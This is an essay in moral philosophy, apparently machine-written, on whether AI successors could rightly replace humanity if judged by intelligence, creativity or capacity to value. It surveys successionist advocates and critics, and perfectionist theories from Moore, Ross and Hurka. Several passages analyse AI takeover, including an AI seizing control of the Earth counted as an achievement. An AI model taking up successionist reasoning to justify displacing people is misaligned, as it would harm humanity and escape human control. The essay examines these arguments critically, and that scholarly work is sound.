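# Judging a successor to humanity by its intelligence, creativity and capacity for value

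## What it means to judge a successor by its abilities

Some philosophers, computer scientists and entrepreneurs hold that artificial minds could one day take humanity's place, and that people could rightly accept this if those minds were good enough. Many of them take "good enough" to mean more intelligent, knowledgeable or creative than humans, or able to value more kinds of things. Critics answer that a machine could have all of those abilities without anyone, including the machine, being better off. The disagreement reflects an older one in ethics about whether excellence is worth anything when nobody benefits from it.

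The two sides met in September 2025 at an invite-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor", a phrase the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses for an AI so capable and valuable that humans would gladly leave the future to it. Brad Carson, a former congressman and Under Secretary of the Army, objected. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he said, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He added that this option was still open, but most of the room disagreed.

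Carson's remark doesn't depend on doubting what AI will be able to do. A person can expect machines to outdo humans at everything and still want them as tools. The others in the room needed a reason why enough ability would make the handover acceptable, in addition to a forecast about ability.

That reason takes the form of a successor criterion, a condition that an artificial civilisation would have to meet before it would be acceptable or good for it to replace humanity. A capability criterion is a successor criterion that ranks candidates by abilities such as intelligence, knowledge, creativity or reach. Many successor criteria depend on other things. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and he would count the disappearance of consciousness from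 the universe as perhaps a total loss. A highly intelligent machine could fail on both counts. Alexander allows that we might get lucky, and that consciousness might come with any information processing good enough to outcompete us. Intelligence would then be a reliable sign of consciousness, but he would still care about the consciousness rather than the intelligence.

### Will it happen, would it be good, should we do it?

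Discussions of succession tend to conflate three claims: that artificial minds will take over from humanity, that this would be good, and that we ought to bring it about. Each can be true while the others are false. A criterion for judging a successor bears directly only on the second claim, that the succession would be good.

People often predict that AI will take over from humans without approving of it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought permanent rule by a (hopefully benevolent) AI was unavoidable once superintelligence arrived. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he was more afraid that everyone would die. He was describing a world in which humans live on without power, not one in which they are replaced, but judging a successor requires the same separation of prediction from approval.

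Others move from predicting succession to recommending that we accept it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton calling succession "inevitable" and saying that "we should not resist" it, though his full argument has more to it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first without a further premise. Death is inevitable too, yet people sensibly see doctors to delay it. Resistance might delay a takeover by machines for centuries, or change which machines take over. Also, if succession will come whatever anyone does, nobody can be obliged to bring it about, and the only choices left concern its timing and form.

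A favourable judgement of a successor also doesn't imply a duty to build it. A new school might serve a district better than the houses on its site, but the council would still need the residents' consent. Someone who thinks humans have rights against being replaced can agree that a machine civilisation would be splendid and still refuse to build it.

A fourth position, easily confused with these, comes from the forum essay *Why I am not a successionist*. It accepts that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor, but it rejects choosing an AI successor over our own descendants because it would be "better". In the first case the alternative is an empty universe, so quite modest qualities might be enough to justify a successor. If humanity would otherwise carry on, the successor has to be worth more than everything it displaces, and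 those qualities may fall far short.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a forum post from October 2025, offers a psychological explanation for why these claims get bundled together. AI risk is painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present replacement as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable." This seems a plausible account of how the ideas spread, but it has no bearing on whether they are true, since a comforting belief can also be correct.

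### Welfare and excellence

Whether we can judge a successor to humanity by its abilities depends on what makes an outcome good.

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Curing a man's toothache, for example, raises his welfare. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Someone who holds an objective list theory might count knowledge or friendship as good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring. Heathwood (2010) warns against confusing what is good for a person with what is simply good, which is easy to do because it is usually a good thing when a person gets something good for her. Heathwood also distinguishes a life that goes well from a morally good life, since wicked people sometimes prosper.

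Welfarism is the view that only welfare makes an outcome better or worse. Bramble, in *Welfarism*, says that which of two possible worlds is better depends entirely on how the individuals in them are faring. Suppose a town could restore a mosaic in a cellar that it is about to seal for ever. For a welfarist, the restoration would add value only if it improved someone's welfare, for instance if the restorers enjoyed the work or the townspeople took pleasure in knowing the mosaic was whole.

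Perfectionism is the view that excellence, such as knowledge, achievement or the development of one's nature, is good in itself. Suppose a woman spends her evenings learning a difficult piano sonata, though she would have been just as cheerful watching television. A perfectionist thinks learning the sonata added something good to her life that television would not have.

That example leaves open who the excellence is good for. In *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Gilabert describes a traditional perfectionism about well-being, on which a living thing has certain capacities by nature and a life lived according to them is good for it. On this view, the pianist herself benefits from her excellence. A welfarist could accept this, since excellence would be part of welfare.

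Impersonal perfectionism is the stronger view that excellence makes the world better even if it is good for nobody. Suppose a retired bookkeeper finds an elegant solution to an old chess problem, but he disliked the work, gets nothing from the result and throws the paper away. An impersonal perfectionist, unlike a welfarist, can say that finding the solution still made the world slightly better.

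Capability criteria belong to this perfectionist family because they rank candidates by what they can do or know, not by how their lives go. But only some perfectionists can use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) traces the tradition through Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and T. H. Green, who all tied the human good to the development of human nature, which a machine doesn't have. One could widen the theory so that each kind of being flourishes by its own nature, but then a cat living a full cat's life may be doing as well, by its own standard, as a philosopher living a full human life, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the cleverer creature. To rank humans and machines on one scale, the defender of a capability criterion needs goods whose worth doesn't depend on species. Some theories offer such goods. The Stanford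 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguish perfectionism about human nature from perfectionism about objective goods, and count nonhumanistic versions among the latter.

A second difficulty is that only an impartial perfectionism could require humanity to make way for somebody else's excellence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), some perfectionists hold that each person's basic task is to pursue his own perfection, while impartial perfectionists hold that he has an equally basic reason to promote everyone else's. The Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick claimed that no moralist would recommend sacrificing one's own perfection to perfect others. He mainly had moral virtue in mind, so his remark doesn't settle the matter for knowledge or creativity, but it shows how unusual the demand is.

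In people, ability, excellence in using it, and benefit from using it usually occur together, but in machines they may not. Ability is what a being can do, and a woman with perfect pitch has it even if she never plays. Excellence is using the ability well, as when she plays a sonata superbly. Benefit is what playing does for her, and she may play superbly and be miserable. A chess program on a phone has enormous ability at chess and uses it superbly, but hardly anyone thinks it benefits from winning. Most people who admire human intelligence have never had to say which of the three they admire.

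Welfarists can favour replacing humanity without judging successors by their capabilities. *Eigenism (2026)* describes the reasoning. If digital minds are cheaper to run, quicker to multiply and easier to keep happy than humans, then a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, should prefer them. The paper avoids this conclusion by rejecting the impartial standpoint and giving most weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* generalised the worry, saying that anyone who specifies what determines value allows for the possibility that replacing humans is optimal. That seems right for any impartial standard that something other than a human could meet. The commenter took this as a reason not to rule out every form of succession in advance, though someone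 more attached to humanity could instead take it as a reason to doubt impartial standards.

### Four questions for any criterion

"Intelligence" might mean a score on reasoning problems, success in reaching goals across many environments, or the range of subjects a mind can understand, and the choice of meaning could change which of two candidates ranks higher. It also matters whether the measured quantity is valuable in itself or only a sign of something else, as intelligence would be in Alexander's lucky case. A sign is most likely to mislead when we apply it to minds built very differently from ours.

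Must the thing being measured be good for someone? If so, a civilisation of unfeeling machines will probably fail the test, however much it discovers, though this depends on the theory of welfare. Many philosophers think that only sentient beings, those capable of experiences that feel good or bad, can have lives that go well or badly. Someone who accepts Gilabert's schema need not agree, since a rose can thrive without feeling anything, but the schema covers living things, and extending it to software would take a separate argument. A related idea is moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake. An impersonal perfectionist can deny that the thing being measured must be good for anyone, but then has to explain why excellence that is good for nobody should outweigh the people it displaces.

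A third test of the criterion is whether a clever system with a trivial aim could meet it. Knowing a mind's abilities does little to predict how it will use them. A machine could reason better than every scientist alive and use all of that reasoning to store more digits of pi. It would still qualify under a criterion based only on ability. The usual fix is to also require a capacity to value, meaning the ability to recognise, care about and respond to things as good. This helps, but a similar problem remains, because a mind might value many things, all of them petty or cruel.

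Finally, a criterion is self-validating if whichever system comes out on top passes it because it came out on top. A king uses such a criterion when he cites the fact that he is on the throne as proof of his right to it. Survival, growth and the power to outcompete rivals are clear examples. Intelligence is a less clear one, because a virus could wipe out humanity without being intelligent. But any AI that displaced humanity by out-thinking it would have shown a great deal of intelligence in doing so, so the criterion would rule out almost no winner of that kind. One way to check a criterion is to imagine a takeover by the system whose aims one would most detest and see whether that system passes too.

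### Who holds these views in 2026

This position is commonly called AI successionism, the view that artificial minds should, or may well, take humanity's place. The name covers both people who endorse that outcome and people who only think it likely. Faggella and Sutton are the view's most visible advocates. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose recollection is repeated in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the Google cofounder Larry Page told guests at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* finds that such ideas are gaining momentum. It separates successionists like Faggella, who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, from more extreme cases such as Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion worshipping an AI godhead.

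Musk's own position is less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that several readers took the post as a wish to see humans replaced. In it, Musk treats superintelligence as humanity's success, but he doesn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

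No one seems to know how common the view is, either. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of the AI safety community endorses replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI, but this is the writer's impression and isn't based on a count. The view is also easy to confuse with "handoverism", the plan to let AIs take charge of the world. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* maintains that most AI companies and their leaders know this plan is deeply unwanted but have no better solution. People who hand over power for that reason have not judged AIs worthier than humans.

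In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the term “AI successionism” does harm because it covers only people who want separate, newly built AIs to displace humanity. According to Torres, many more people in Silicon Valley want humanity to be succeeded by posthumans, which are beings descended from humans or built by them, with abilities far beyond any present human's. They want these posthumans to be transformed versions of us, created through radical enhancement or by copying minds into computers. Some of them strongly object to AI successionism, so someone who knows only that term may think that everyone who isn't an AI successionist expects ordinary humans to continue.

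Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an example. In May 2026 Altman wrote that his company wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them", which is close to what Carson told the symposium. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with Altman's 2017 essay, in which he argued that humanity could either act as a "biological bootloader" and fade away or find a way to merge with the machines.

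Someone might welcome posthumans and want ordinary humans to live alongside them. Torres calls this the coexistence view, in contrast to the replacement view, and finds it wholly implausible, arguing that humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources that the posthumans could put to purposes they thought better. Torres may be right, but this is a forecast, and a person who fails to foresee humanity's disappearance hasn't endorsed it. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that the species should die out, but still lists him among the examples.

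The narrower complaint about the label is sound, and it shows that a capability criterion covers more than machines. If greater intelligence or creativity entitles a successor to take humanity's place, it doesn't matter whether the successor began as software or as a person whose brain was scanned. An enhanced human elite could claim the same right to take everyone else's place. People who find the criterion attractive for a distant machine civilisation might like it less if it favoured richer people in their own society.

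## Moore, Hurka and excellence that nobody enjoys

The best-known argument about whether anything can be good when nobody benefits from it concerns scenery.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick claimed that nothing apart from the qualities of human beings seems good, on reflection, unless it stands in some relation to a conscious mind. People call landscapes beautiful, but he thought no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human could ever contemplate. He argued that when people say beauty is objective, they mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist without any mind.

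Sidgwick took a similar view of knowledge. It can exist only in minds, yet a person may care more about its growth than about who has it, as some people who would welcome machine successors do. Sidgwick thought people would give up this attitude if they saw the alternatives clearly. He concluded that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they add to happiness or to the perfection of human existence.

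He meant the word "human" seriously. He said that nobody proposes to perfect animals for their own sake, and he also refused to count "the existence of beings above the human" as a practical end. He was thinking mainly of God, whose goodness theologians don't expect us to increase. His only reason for excluding other superhuman intelligences was that science could not "at present" discuss our influence on them. That reason no longer applies once people can build such beings.

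### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

G. E. Moore answered Sidgwick in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked his readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the one or recoil from the other. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. He thought we would have a duty to produce it rather than the ugly one if we could, and if nothing better was available.

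Moore needed only one imaginable counterexample to refute Sidgwick's claim that beauty apart from minds is never a rational aim. He admitted that his case was extreme, that nobody would ever face the choice, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But he argued that if beauty makes an empty world better, it also adds some value of its own to an inhabited one.

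Moore's example has a gap because it excludes only humans. Sidgwick had allowed that the relation might be to "some consciousness or feeling", and the beautiful world could easily have birds in it, which might be doing much better than anything living in the filth. To test Sidgwick's claim, we have to remove every creature that can feel from both worlds. Most people would probably still prefer the beautiful world, though perhaps with less conviction.

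A more serious worry is that imagining the worlds puts an observer back into them. In the eighteenth century, George Berkeley made a crude form of this objection, arguing that nobody can conceive of an unconceived object because whoever tries is conceiving it. His argument confuses the act of imagining with the thing imagined. A man can imagine a planet with no people on it without imagining himself there, so Moore's case is coherent. But our verdict on it may still be unreliable. We feel some disgust when we picture the heap of filth, which Moore told his readers to fill with whatever is "most disgusting to us, for whatever reason". Disgust helps humans avoid disease, and a dung beetle might rank the worlds differently. Since we can't turn the reaction off, it's hard to know whether we are judging the worlds or an imaginary visit to them.

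We can test Moore's judgment that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one, even if nobody ever sees either, by describing the worlds in a way that doesn't help us picture them. Suppose an engineer offers a choice between two lifeless planets, which she describes only through long tables of the position and composition of every rock. She adds that a human visitor would have found the first planet beautiful and the second ugly, but that no visitor will ever come. Some people will say there is still a reason to choose the first, but that reason now seems to depend on what a visitor would have felt, which brings them close to Sidgwick's view that beauty matters only in relation to conscious beings.

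Moore's choice also requires no sacrifice, and people will act on very slight reasons when they lose nothing by it. It would be more revealing to ask what they would give up. Few would let a child have a toothache for a week to improve a mountain range that nobody will ever see.

In Chapter VI of *Principia Ethica*, Moore conceded that the mere existence of beauty has value "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of the consciousness of beauty. He thought the greatest goods by far were personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things.

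On Moore's analysis of the enjoyment of beauty, a successor would need both to detect the beautiful qualities of a picture and to feel an emotion that suits them. He thought the emotion has little value by itself, as when someone has the feeling that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony inspires but no awareness of the notes. The same emotion directed at something ugly, he thought, is often positively bad. He called such combinations organic unities, meaning that the value of the whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. On his account, a mind that cares intensely about the wrong things can be worse than one that doesn't care at all.

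Moore also thought that knowledge can add to the value of a larger whole, which is a weaker claim than that knowledge is good on its own. He compared two universes in which someone spends eternity enjoying lovely scenery and admirable company, one where these are real and one where they are an illusion. He judged the second greatly inferior, partly because the person's belief would be false.

By 1912 Moore no longer granted unseen beauty even negligible value. In *Ethics*, a short book for general readers, he held that nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness. On that view the empty beautiful world is no better in itself than the filth. Some thirty years later he wrote that he preferred *Ethics* to *Principia*, which he thought far more confused, so the change was probably deliberate.

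Moore's 1903 position therefore gives a defender of capability criteria a tiebreaker at most. On his view, a universe in which unfeeling machines made exquisite objects for ever would be better than a dead one, but it wouldn't be worth giving up a single friendship for. Raval (2023), in *An Axiology of Aesthetics for Existential Risk*, suggests that when we ask what we want the world to go on for, we find that we value it aesthetically, and that this points to a good beyond anyone's well-being. Even if that's right, most of what Moore valued in beauty was the appreciation of it, which is a reason to preserve beings who can appreciate it.

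### Ross on knowledge

The wider idea that some things besides happiness are good in themselves survived Moore's change of mind, and he was never the only one to hold it. In *Moore in the Middle* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Hurka notes that early reviewers praised the clarity of *Principia* but disputed its novelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) attributes similar views to Hastings Rashdall, Franz Brentano and J. M. E. McTaggart.

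W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that knowledge is good in itself. He asked readers to compare two states of the universe that contain equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, distributed in the same way. In one, people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better than in the other. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the state with more understanding is better. He also thought that knowing general principles is worth more than knowing isolated facts.

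This is a better test than Moore's, since the universes have people in them and Ross holds their pleasure fixed. But that holds their welfare fixed only if welfare consists of pleasure. Someone who thinks knowledge is good for the knower will say the first universe is better because its people are better off. Ross's comparison can't distinguish that view from the view that knowledge makes the world better without benefiting anybody. It's also hard to imagine the pleasure being equal, because we expect people who understand nature to have better medicine and fewer unpleasant surprises.

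Ross wrote that if we imagine a universe with no minds, we will find nothing in it that we can call good in itself. He considered knowledge a state of mind, so a library that no one will ever read contains no knowledge. On this view, a theorem printed by a machine has value as knowledge only if someone, possibly the machine, knows it.

### Hurka's account of human nature

Ross listed goods without explaining why they are good. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Hurka appealed to human nature to explain this. He argued that certain properties make humans human, and that a good life develops those properties to a high degree. It is difficult to say which properties these are.

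If the human good consisted in developing the properties that only humans have, it would include lighting fires and, as the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out, having sex without regard to season. But it would be odd to say that the best life does these things to the highest degree. Our good would also depend on what animals or machines can do. If chimpanzees or computers learned algebra, algebra would no longer be distinctively human, so it would no longer be part of the human good.

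Suppose instead that we pick the properties essential to humans, those without which a thing couldn't be human. These include taking up space and being identical to oneself, which are also properties of gravel. Hurka's solution was to count only the essential properties that depend on our being living things, which excludes the ones we share with gravel. Taken literally, this restriction also excludes computers, since they aren't alive.

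Hurka thought that this test left a living body and two kinds of rationality, each with its own form of perfection. Physical perfection is the good functioning of the body, and athletic feats are its highest examples. Theoretical perfection develops our capacity to form beliefs, and knowledge is its main example. Practical perfection develops our capacity to form aims and carry them out, as when people achieve something difficult.

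In his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) later described knowledge and achievement as mirror images, because to know something you make your mind fit the world, and to achieve something you make the world fit your mind. Both also need the right connection between mind and world. For knowledge, he said, the facts must help to explain your belief, so a man who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time. For achievement the connection runs the other way. A golfer who slices the ball into a tree and sees it bounce into the hole has got what he wanted, but he hasn't achieved much.

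### Scoring beliefs and aims

Hurka needed a way to rank knowledge by its worth without just listing his favourite subjects. He reasoned that if rationality is what we should develop, the measure should be formal, depending on the scope and structure of beliefs and aims and not on their subject matter. A belief or aim has more *extent* if its content covers more time, space or objects. "Metals expand when heated" has more extent than "this spoon is warm". It has more *dominance* if more of a person's other beliefs or aims sit below it in a hierarchy, as observations sit below the law that explains them and the steps of a plan sit below its goal.

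Suppose Ana has memorised twelve unrelated phone numbers, while Ben knows seven things about astronomy. The most general is the law of gravitation, which explains two others, that the Moon's pull raises tides and that anything orbiting the Sun moves faster when it's nearer the Sun. The first explains why his local harbour has two high tides a day and why the tides are largest near the new and full moon. The second explains why the Earth moves fastest in January and why the northern winter is shorter than the northern summer.

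A simple way to score dominance is to give each item one point, plus one point for every item below it.

| | Items known | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 phone numbers | 12 × 1 | 12 |
| Ben | 1 law | 1 + 6 = 7 | |
| | 2 intermediate facts | 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 | |
| | 4 particular facts | 4 × 1 = 4 | 17 |

Ben scores higher although he knows fewer things. Counting extent would widen the gap, because the law covers every body in the universe and a phone number covers one phone. The scoring also rewards depth heavily. If each of Ben's four particular facts explained two more, he would know fifteen things and score 15 + 14 + 12 + 8 = 49. That would roughly double what he knows and nearly triple his score, whereas doubling the number of phone numbers Ana knows would only double her score.

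But if Ana learns six more phone numbers, she has eighteen points and overtakes Ben, which can't be right if Ross was right about general principles. The total also depends on how we divide up the facts, since we could split "the harbour has two high tides a day" into a separate fact for each day. A perfectionist could discount trivial items or give extent more weight, but she would have to say by how much, and the bare idea of rationality doesn't settle that.

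Formal measures also ignore whether an aim is any good. Hurka was happy with this up to a point, because it let him explain why difficult games are worth playing even when nothing important is at stake. But a swindler who spends thirty years building a worldwide network of fake charities also seems to have a good deal of practical perfection, since his aim extends across continents and organises thousands of smaller steps. Hurka could accept this, as he rejected the traditional view that perfecting oneself necessarily involves treating others well. He could still condemn the swindler for damaging other people's lives, because his theory gives each person a duty to promote everybody's perfection.

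The swindler's case gets worse at a larger scale. An AI that seized control of the Earth would have achieved an aim of enormous extent through millions of subordinate steps, and a more complete conquest would score higher. Judging aims by their extent therefore comes close to letting a conqueror prove its excellence by conquering. Extent works better as a criterion for beliefs, since conquering the world doesn't make anyone's beliefs about it true. Hurka could count the ruined lives of the conquered against the achievement, but whether they would outweigh it depends on how one adds up excellence across lives.

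### Perfection without benefit

Many philosophers treat perfectionism as a theory of welfare. Dale Dorsey defines it that way in *Three arguments for perfectionism* (2010), as does Gwen Bradford in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016). But Hurka holds that perfection is simply good, and he doesn't claim that it's good for the person who has it.

Bradford discusses Daniel Haybron's example of Angela, a diplomat who can either retire in comfort or continue demanding work that uses her abilities more fully. Retirement seems at least as good for her. A perfectionist about welfare has to explain how that could be so, perhaps by arguing, as Bradford does, that seeking pleasure and avoiding pain are also part of human nature. Hurka doesn't need to explain this because he separates excellence from welfare. He can agree that Angela would be better off retired and add that her life would contain more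 excellence if she kept working.

The separation also protects Hurka from an objection that the philosopher Peter Railton raised against some theories of welfare. Railton thought that whatever is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. A woman might be a superb surgeon and loathe the work, even after careful reflection. It's hard to believe that her excellence benefits her, and Hurka doesn't have to say that it does.

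But Angela can ask why she should care. If retirement would be better for her and nobody else needs her at the embassy, the only reason left to stay is that it would be more excellent, and many people will find that a weak reason. A similar question arises when someone proposes that humanity should make way for a more excellent civilisation. Again, the people who give something up aren't the ones who gain, and if the successors are unfeeling machines, perhaps nobody gains.

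### Kitcher's and Dorsey's objections

Some critics doubt that human nature can support perfectionism. Philip Kitcher made Hurka's book his main target in *Essence and perfection* (1999). Roughly, he argues that perfectionists must identify human nature without relying on prior views about what is valuable, or else human nature can't explain why anything is valuable. But biology doesn't provide an essence that includes reasoning and leaves out the traits perfectionists don't value. Members of a species vary, and some human beings never form complicated beliefs or plans. If the perfectionist instead picks the properties that strike her as important, her theory rests on that judgment and the appeal to human nature adds nothing.

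Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition can reply that Kitcher demands too much of the idea of a nature. It is still true that cats have four legs when one cat loses a leg, because the statement describes how cats normally live rather than every individual. We might describe human nature in the same way. This seems a good defence of talking about human nature, but I don't think it restores the link with value, because jealousy is also part of how humans normally live.

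In his objection, Dorsey asks us to imagine scientists discovering that some silly or unpleasant capacity, such as the capacity to suffer hypothermia, belongs to the human essence. If developing our essence made a life good, we should feel at least some pressure to admit that shivering on a mountainside improves a life, but we feel none. This suggests that we were attracted to knowledge and achievement all along, and that the general principle about human nature appealed to us because of them.

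Bradford replies that an absurd list of properties discredits only the account of human nature that produces it, though the general principle would be in trouble if every account failed. She adds that hypothermia is very unlikely to make the list, because it tends to kill people, which conflicts with developing anything else. But this reply excludes only harmful capacities. Humming is harmless and compatible with everything else we do, and nobody thinks that more humming makes a life proportionately better.

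She then raises a worry of her own, which she calls the deep problem, about why developing the human essence should be valuable at all. She answers that every theory of well-being eventually faces a question like this, and that hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for us either. This is a fair reply to hedonists, though pleasure at least seems good to the person feeling it.

### A scale for every kind of mind

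Even if Hurka's account withstands these objections, it defines excellence relative to a being's own nature, so it can't rank humans against machines, just as it can't rank philosophers against cats. His measures of extent and dominance apply to any mind that has beliefs and aims, but he argued for them from the premise that rationality is essential to humans. Without that premise, they need some other justification to be used for comparing species.

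One candidate is a broader kind. The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green and his modern interpreter David Brink understand human nature as the nature of a responsible agent, who can step back from her desires and ask what would be best. A machine could be such an agent, and it would then share our good. But each of us belongs to many kinds. A woman may be a mammal, a rational agent and a citizen of Portugal, and the perfectionist has to explain why one of these kinds determines her good and the others don't. Her ability to deliberate obviously matters to whether she is responsible for what she does, but it's less obvious why it should determine what makes her life go well.

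On another proposal, the relevant kind is valuers, beings who care about things for their own sakes. A valuer flourishes when its values are coherent and fitting and the world lives up to them. This account connects more naturally with a person's good, but it doesn't help those who want to rank candidates by power or intelligence. A gardener who wants a few sensible things and gets them may flourish more than a galactic mind whose projects keep failing.

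The remaining option is to drop kinds and say that knowledge and achievement are good wherever they occur. Hurka later describes them as two ways for mind and world to fit each other, without mentioning any species. This gives the defender of a capability criterion the shared scale she needs. But she loses the explanation that human nature was supposed to provide and has to rely on intuitions like the one about Ross's universes. She also has to explain why the list contains these goods. Humans wrote it and are better at knowledge and achievement than any other animal, so another species might have listed different goods.

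### Why excellence might only seem good in itself

Welfarists have to explain why so many people think excellence is good apart from anyone's welfare. Sidgwick offered an explanation in a later part of the *Methods*, where he observed that common sense praises knowledge, beauty and other ideal goods roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He considered apparently useless knowledge only a partial exception, because long-fruitless discoveries have unexpectedly become useful, inquiry gives the inquirer innocent pleasure, and the habit of mind behind it tends to produce useful results in the end.

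People also get much of this happiness only if they care about the activity itself. Someone who takes up the violin just to feel good will probably soon give up. So even a person who cared only about happiness would have reason to raise children to love music and learning for their own sake, and those children would grow up sincerely believing that music and learning are good apart from happiness.

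This explanation doesn't show that the belief is false. A perfectionist can point out that Ross made the pleasure in his two universes equal and the preference remained. The welfarist will answer that the habits of a lifetime persist even when we are told to assume equal pleasure. The welfarist's answer is stronger, at least for machines. We learned to admire ability among creatures who nearly always felt something when they used it. If that is where the admiration comes from, we should expect to admire a machine that feels nothing just as much, and our admiration would be poor evidence that its work has any value. To answer this, a perfectionist would need a case in which excellence still seems good after we remove the pleasure, the minds and the imaginary audience. The most famous attempt was Moore's beautiful world, which he later stopped believing in.

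## Weighing great achievements against many lives

Even if excellence makes the world better when it benefits nobody, we would still have to decide how much of it could make up for the loss of a given number of lives. Someone who valued excellence a little might save a Stradivarius from a burning concert hall before the chairs, but someone who valued it enormously might save the violin before a person.

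### Nietzsche and Rawls

In *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874), Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that humanity should work continually at producing great individuals, and that it has no other task. He thought an ordinary person could give her life the highest value by living for the good of the rarest and most valuable people rather than the majority. According to *Radical Humanism*, he loathed the slogan of the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and he was angry that anyone would "permit numbers to decide" a matter of worth and meaning.

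Nietzsche drew an analogy with plants and animals, claiming that a species reaches its goal in its few highest members, at the point where it passes into a higher species, and not in the mass of its members or their well-being. This is poor biology, since evolution has no goals and the ancestors of a new species are whichever individuals happened to leave descendants. But successionists often think of humanity the same way, as something whose value lies in what comes after it.

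Nietzsche's great individuals were philosophers, artists and saints, though, so he wasn't ranking people by intelligence alone. He also opens the essay by calling every man "a unique miracle", and he blames laziness more than lack of talent for most people living like a herd. On a gentler reading, he wants his readers to use great people as models for becoming themselves. That fits the opening well, but it's harder to reconcile with his advice to live for the good of the rarest individuals.

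The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999 edition), used Nietzsche as his example of a strict perfectionist. Strict perfectionists hold only one principle, that society should arrange its institutions and people's duties to achieve as much excellence as possible in art, science and culture. Moderate perfectionists weigh excellence against other things, such as liberty and welfare. Rawls asked whether the achievements of the ancient Greeks could justify slavery, if the Greeks had needed slaves to produce them. A strict perfectionist has to say yes, but a moderate one can say no if she gives enough weight to considerations such as liberty and welfare.

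Rawls objected to strict perfectionism by asking which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, social position or beliefs about what makes life worthwhile. They would have no agreed standard of excellence. Anyone who accepted strict perfectionism would risk losing her freedom, perhaps even her religious freedom, for the sake of somebody else's standard. Against the moderate version, he argued that our judgments of excellence depend too much on taste and on our sense of propriety to justify limiting anyone's liberty, though people who love opera can still join together and pay for it.

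Both objections rest on the claim with which Rawls began the book, that each person has an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. This would protect humans from a government that planned to replace them with something more splendid. But it concerns what institutions may do to people, so Nietzsche could accept it and still insist that a world with more great individuals would be better.

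### Four ways to add up excellence

To compare worlds, a perfectionist needs a rule for combining the excellence of everyone in them. The total rule adds it up. The average rule divides that total by the number of individuals. The highest-peak rule, which is closest to Nietzsche's view, counts only the level of the most excellent individual. Under lexical priority, any amount of the best things outranks any amount of the rest, much as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B.

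Suppose that eight billion people each have an excellence of 10 and a single machine has an excellence of 1,000,000. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis uses comparisons of this kind to argue for building godlike machines. The table compares worlds with only the humans, only the machine, and both. For lexical priority, it assumes that only the machine has any of the best things.

| Rule | Humans only | Machine only | Both | Order, best first |
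|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 billion | 1 million | 80.001 billion | both, humans, machine |
| Average | 10 | 1,000,000 | about 10.0001 | machine, both, humans |
| Highest peak | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | machine and both tie, then humans |
| Lexical priority | 80 billion of the rest | 1 million of the best | 1 million of the best, 80 billion of the rest | both, machine, humans |

The machine ranks above the humans on every rule except the total. But only the average rule implies that the world would be better with the machine alone. Under the highest-peak rule or lexical priority, humans who take nothing from the machine do not make the world worse. That changes when the two compete for resources. If covering all the farmland with solar panels would raise the machine's score from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001, covering it is better under both rules, even though everyone would starve.

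The result under lexical priority also depends on the level at which the best things begin. If level 10 includes some of them, the rule favors the humans, who have 80 billion units of the best things to the machine's one million. So no one can use the rule to choose between humans and machines without first setting that level, and most of the disagreement will be about where to set it.

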